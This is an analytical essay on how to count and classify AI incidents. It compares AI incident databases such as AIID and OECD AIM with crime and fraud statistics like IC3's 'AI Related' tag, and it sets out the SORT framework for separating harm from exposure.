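Suppose editors add 14 such incidents in the next three months, a 75% rise from 8. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 29% of the time. The second count would have to reach 20 to pass the usual 5% significance threshold. For a category as large as IC3's government impersonation, with 32,424 complaints, a change of about 1.5% would be enough. Both calculations assume that incidents happen independently, but one scam campaign or faulty update can cause many at once, so the real thresholds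 are higher.

The editors' choices may affect the counts more than chance does. Of the 25 new incidents under political influence operations, 14 concern Kosovo. Atherton explains that AI-made videos around the country's election prompted a search of local coverage, which then extended back to earlier cases. The search preserved cases that the international press had mostly ignored, but Atherton warns against reading such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

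The date an incident enters the database can also be misleading. The eight civil-rights incidents include a wrongful arrest from 2021 and another from 2024. Charting incidents by the date of the harm avoids this, but counts for the most recent years will look too low until the editors add the remaining incidents.

Incidents are spread very unevenly across the 24 subdomains of MIT's domain taxonomy. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, fraud, scams and targeted manipulation make up the vast majority of incidents in the malicious actors domain, and most system failures fall under "Lack of Capability or Robustness". An even split of the 148 new incidents would put about six in each subdomain, but if two subdomains took half of them, the other 22 would average about three each.

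AIID's users would do better to look for trends by combining the subdomains into the seven domains and comparing whole years. At the recent rate of about 490 incidents a year, a domain would average 70. A rise from 70 to 96 would be statistically significant at the 5% level.

OECD AIM has more than ten times as many entries as AIID, but many of them do not describe a specific harmful event. Its entries for November 2026 include a German official's forecast that AI could eliminate 800,000 jobs over 15 years, and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre components. The monitor classifies both as hazards, and it classifies a survey about employers rehiring workers they had replaced with AI as an incident. Police do not record crimes that someone expects to happen, so the OECD total is not comparable with police totals. Mengesha and colleagues add that the monitor groups articles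 within a rolling four-day window, so a later article about the same event can create a second entry.

### Which crime rules fit which harms

Some rules from crime coding work well for AI incidents, but others depend on facts that AI cases often lack.

| Harm | What works | What needs changing | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled fraud | Coding the type of fraud and adding a tag for AI | The tag should show the strength of the evidence | Relying on victims to notice AI |
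| Discrimination across many decisions | Recording allegations before a court rules | The unit should be a system's use over a period | One count per victim |
| Psychological harm | Judging conduct by an objective standard | The causal link needs its own field | Choosing the code by the worst outcome |
| Near misses | Counting attempts when someone intended harm | Accidents need a test of what prevented the harm | Using intent to identify every near miss |
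| Harm to public information | Counting a connected series once | The series should be a campaign, not acts against one victim | One count per victim |

A rule that counts victims is hardest to apply to discrimination. Suppose hiring software rejects 600 of 1,000 men and 700 of 1,000 equally qualified women. If it had rejected women at the same rate as men, about 100 fewer women would have been rejected, but nobody can tell which 100. Counting all 700 would include about 600 women the software would have rejected anyway, and counting only those who can prove that discrimination caused their rejection might give zero.

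When software assesses many people, the coder should record its use over a stated period as one incident, with the number of people assessed and each group's rejection rate. An AIID entry from 2026 describes an allegation that Meta's AI-assisted layoffs disproportionately selected employees on protected leave. A single dismissal could not show this, so the codebook should require a comparison between groups, or a finding by a court or regulator, before coders treat discrimination as established. Without either, they can record it as alleged.

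For psychological harm, a useful model is the FBI definition of harassment, which includes conduct that would cause a reasonable person to fear for their safety or suffer substantial emotional distress. A coder can apply this test without knowing exactly what the victim felt or what else was happening in their life. Coders of AI incidents could similarly record what a chatbot said, such as whether it encouraged self-harm, which a transcript can often show. Whether the conversation contributed to a later death belongs in a separate field. If coders chose the main category by the worst outcome, as police do when a serious injury makes an assault aggravated, the category would depend on whether the chatbot contributed to the death, which is the most disputed fact.

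Coders need different rules for near misses in crimes and in accidents. Scammers used a live deepfake of the head of Veriff, an identity-verification company, in an attempted fraud. That fits the criminal-law idea of an attempt, because they meant to cause harm. A Zoox robotaxi that crossed into the opposing lane and stopped near oncoming traffic doesn't fit that idea, because nobody intended a crash. For accidents, the coder has to ask what prevented the harm, as AIID and CSET already do. AI databases could also publish near misses separately, as police do with ignored phishing emails.

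Harm to public information has no obvious victim to count. A fake election video may slightly mislead thousands of people, most of whom will never find out. AIID has one entry for AI-generated airport videos showing voters in favour of the Kosovo politician Albin Kurti, and another for videos showing voters against him. A coder could adapt the police's finished incident rule and count each campaign once, if there is evidence that the same people made the videos. The number of views should be in a separate field, because people can watch a video without believing it. If a video impersonates a real person, that person is an identifiable victim, and the coder can apply the ordinary rule to the damage to their reputation.

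### How fraud agencies mark AI

AI-enabled fraud belongs in both AI incident records and fraud records, and fraud agencies have started to mark it. IC3 introduced an "AI Related" descriptor in its figures for 2025. Each complaint has one crime type, which must be selected before the descriptor can be added. The descriptor adds an attribute without changing the crime type, so a scam that uses a cloned voice stays in its fraud category.

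The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) counted 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025, or 2.2% of the total, with losses of $893 million. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of those losses. We can't yet identify a trend because IC3 did not use the AI-related descriptor in 2023 or 2024.

The definition is very broad because a complaint qualifies if it refers to artificial intelligence, whether or not it shows that the criminals used any. Someone who invested in a fake "AI trading platform" could get the tag even if the scheme used only an ordinary website and a human salesman. Such cases could be common in investment fraud, which has the largest AI-related losses.

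The tag also misses AI that the victim didn't notice. AI-related cases made up $632 million of the more than $8 billion lost to investment scams, and the FBI takes this gap as proof that many victims don't realise how much AI may be involved. That is plausible, but the gap would also exist if most investment scammers didn't use AI. Only evidence about the scams themselves, such as recordings or seized computers, could help distinguish between the two explanations.

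British figures suggest that the wording of a tag greatly affects how many reports receive it. In 2025–26, victims identified AI as a factor in 956 British reports, roughly 0.3% of the frauds reported directly to the police service in a year, compared with 2.2% of IC3 complaints. The two services receive different mixtures of crimes, but that seems unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference.

The American breakdown by crime type is also incomplete. The published categories cover 13,496 of the 22,364 AI-related complaints, about 60%. The gap is smaller in the main table, where 768,452 of roughly a million complaints are in a listed category. The 4,356 AI-related investment complaints are 19% of all AI-related complaints but 32% of the categorised ones, so a quoted share is ambiguous unless the total is stated.

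AIID added 27 scam incidents in three months, while IC3 received about 5,600 AI-related complaints in an average quarter of 2025. AIID is therefore a poor guide to how common these scams are, but its entries can show how they work. In one, scammers used a cloned voice of a woman's daughter in a fake kidnapping call. In another, they used AI-generated images of a missing puppy to request a vet's fee. Fraud agencies could use such cases to write better intake questions.

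### Estimating what nobody reported

Fraud agencies know that most victims never contact them. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* cites a Federal Trade Commission official's warning that reported losses are just a fraction of actual losses. Victim surveys can estimate that fraction by asking a random sample of the public whether they have experienced certain kinds of fraud and whether they reported it. The answers include people who told no agency.

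Mengesha and colleagues cite research for the Commission, based on surveys from 2005 to 2017, which found that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud had complained to a Better Business Bureau or a government body. At that rate, each complaint represents about 21 victims.

The multiplier is much less reliable for one type of fraud today. Mengesha and colleagues use it to suggest that deepfake investment scams may have had 1.24 million victims in 2025. They start from about 62,000 complaints of cryptocurrency investment fraud, but acknowledge that nobody knows how many involved deepfakes. People who lose their savings may also be more likely to complain than people who lose $30 on a fake product, which would make the multiplier too high for investment fraud.

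An estimate by the Consumer Federation of America has a similar weakness. *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (beSpacific, 2026) reports that the federation put the true cost of online crime in 2025 at $148.2 billion, and of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. Both figures are about 7.1 times what IC3 recorded, so the federation seems to have assumed that victims report AI-enabled fraud as often as other crimes. The $148.2 billion already includes the $6.3 billion, because "AI Related" is a tag on complaints that IC3 has already counted.

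No equivalent survey covers AI incidents as a whole, and a general one would be hard to design. A job applicant can't report unfair treatment by software they don't know exists. Rare harms would also be hard to measure. If a harm affects one adult in 100,000, a survey of 30,000 people will probably find no victims. Surveys could work for more common harms that people notice, such as sexual deepfakes. For private conversations with chatbots, the companies' own data may be better.

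Without a survey, researchers have to consider how incidents reach a database. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters. Someone must detect the harm, attribute it to AI, create a record and disclose it, and then the report must be picked up by the database and judged within scope. A fraud victim usually passes the first two easily, because the money is gone and they don't need to know whether AI was involved.

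Differences in the chance of passing each filter compound. If a dramatic robotaxi crash has a 90% chance of passing each of the six filters, about 53% of such crashes will reach the database. If a biased credit-scoring model has a 50% chance at each filter, fewer than 2% of such cases will. The database would then show 34 times as many crashes as biased models even if the two were equally common.

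AIID's coverage also depends partly on which newspapers and languages a small group of people reads. Of its 5,866 submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, and most of those who corresponded with AIID said they found cases during their ordinary reading.

Another way to estimate missing cases is to compare two lists. If one database has 60 wrongful arrests, another has 50 and 40 are on both, the standard estimate of the total is 60 × 50 / 40 = 75. This assumes that being on one list does not make a case more likely to be on the other. AIID and OECD AIM share too many sources for that to hold, so their overlap would be too large and the estimate too low. A list from court records would make a better comparison with AIID, although the two would not be fully independent because journalists also read court records.

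### Separating harm from exposure

Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, wrote that reports of AI-related incidents had risen 50% year on year. According to the OECD page, however, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Neither figure shows whether AI is becoming more dangerous, because the count can rise when more people use AI, and the share can fall when journalists write more about AI in general.

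Mengesha and colleagues designed the SORT framework to separate these effects. An analyst first writes a question with four parts: the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count and the timeframe. For chatbots and self-harm, the subject is conversations between US users and chatbots, and the opportunity arises when a user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is a conversation in which the chatbot encourages or fails to discourage them, and the timeframe is a calendar year.

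The analyst then estimates the harm (H) and the exposure (E), meaning the number of opportunities for harm, in two periods. The best evidence is a direct measurement, followed by a combination of partial sources and then expert judgement. If the experts can't agree, or their plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst abstains. The change in harm per exposure is:

ln(H₂/H₁) − ln(E₂/E₁)

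A negative result means harm grew more slowly than exposure. If exposure is rising, the case is "Mitigating" when harm per exposure falls and "Escalating" when it rises. If exposure is falling, the case is "Receding" when harm per exposure falls and "Concentrating" when it rises. When the evidence can't support a direction, the case is "Unclassifiable".

| Case | Harm | Exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
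| Chatbots and self-harm, 2024 to 2025 | 2.4 million to 4 million conversations | 4 million to 12 million conversations | Mitigating (58.6%) |
| Autonomous vehicle crashes, 2024 to 2025 | 537 to 1,021 crashes | 57 million to 187 million miles | Mitigating (91%) |
| AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms | Sources conflict | No usable estimate | Unclassifiable |
| Wrongful arrests after facial recognition | Too few documented cases | Probably rising | Unclassifiable |
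| Deepfake investment scams | Probably rising | Probably rising | Unclassifiable |

The percentages come from a simulation. The analyst chooses an uncertainty factor for each estimate. A factor of two means the true value has a 95% chance of being between half and double the estimate. The simulation draws random values from these ranges and classifies each draw, treating changes of less than about 5% as flat. In the chatbot case, about 82% of draws are Mitigating and 14% Escalating. A final adjustment moves more weight to Unclassifiable when the draws disagree about a trend's direction, which gives the published 58.6%.

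The result for autonomous vehicles is the most convincing because companies must report specified crashes to the US road-safety regulator. Crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025. The 2025 mileage is less certain because Mengesha and colleagues extrapolated it from Waymo's mileage and two estimates of Waymo's share of the industry. Using either estimate alone gives a 2025 rate of about 4.4 or 7.5, both below the 2024 rate.

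The chatbot result depends on much weaker evidence. OpenAI had said that around 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and Mengesha and colleagues applied this share to all major chatbots. They also used OpenAI's evaluations to assume that 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% after that. But OpenAI had measured these rates on "challenging" conversations, so they may be too high for ordinary ones. Rival chatbots also may not have improved as much.

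If rivals handled a little over a third of the conversations and did not improve, the number of conversations with a harmful response in 2025 would be roughly 5.2 million instead of 4 million. The share would still fall from 60%, but to about 44% instead of 33%. The direction of the change is therefore more reliable than its size. Even if the "Mitigating" label is correct, there would still be millions of harmful conversations, which is why Mengesha and colleagues say readers should always see the estimates beside the label.

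The simulation's uncertainty estimate can also be wrong. The simulation draws harm and exposure independently, but in the chatbot case the harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by the share of bad responses, so an error in the number of users would affect both and cancel out of the ratio. The share of bad responses is the most important source of uncertainty, and the analyst chooses that factor without a formal model of the errors.

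Comparing two periods removes bias only if the bias stays the same. If victims report 5% of cases in both periods, twice as many reports means twice as much harm. But if the reporting rate rises from 5% to 8%, as could easily happen after a famous lawsuit or a new question on a complaint form, reports will rise by 60% with no change in harm. Comparing whole periods can also hide a sharp rise and fall within one of them.

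The language-model search of AIID, which provides a lower limit on harm, reports trends from too few cases. It withholds a trend only if either period has fewer than three full matches. With three matches in one year and six in the next, it would report an increase, although chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time. A minimum of three is reasonable for deciding whether to read the cases, but too low for reporting an increase or decrease.

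Deliberate harm is the hardest to fit into the framework because scammers, unlike companies that publish their cars' mileage, don't disclose how many people they try to deceive. Without that number, researchers can't tell whether a rise in victims comes from more attempts or more convincing ones. Mengesha and colleagues consider "Unclassifiable" a useful finding in such cases because it shows which data are missing. For wrongful arrests, they suggest mandatory disclosure could help. If police had to record every arrest that began with a facial recognition match, and whether prosecutors later dropped the case because of mistaken identity, researchers would have most of what they need to measure both harm and exposure.
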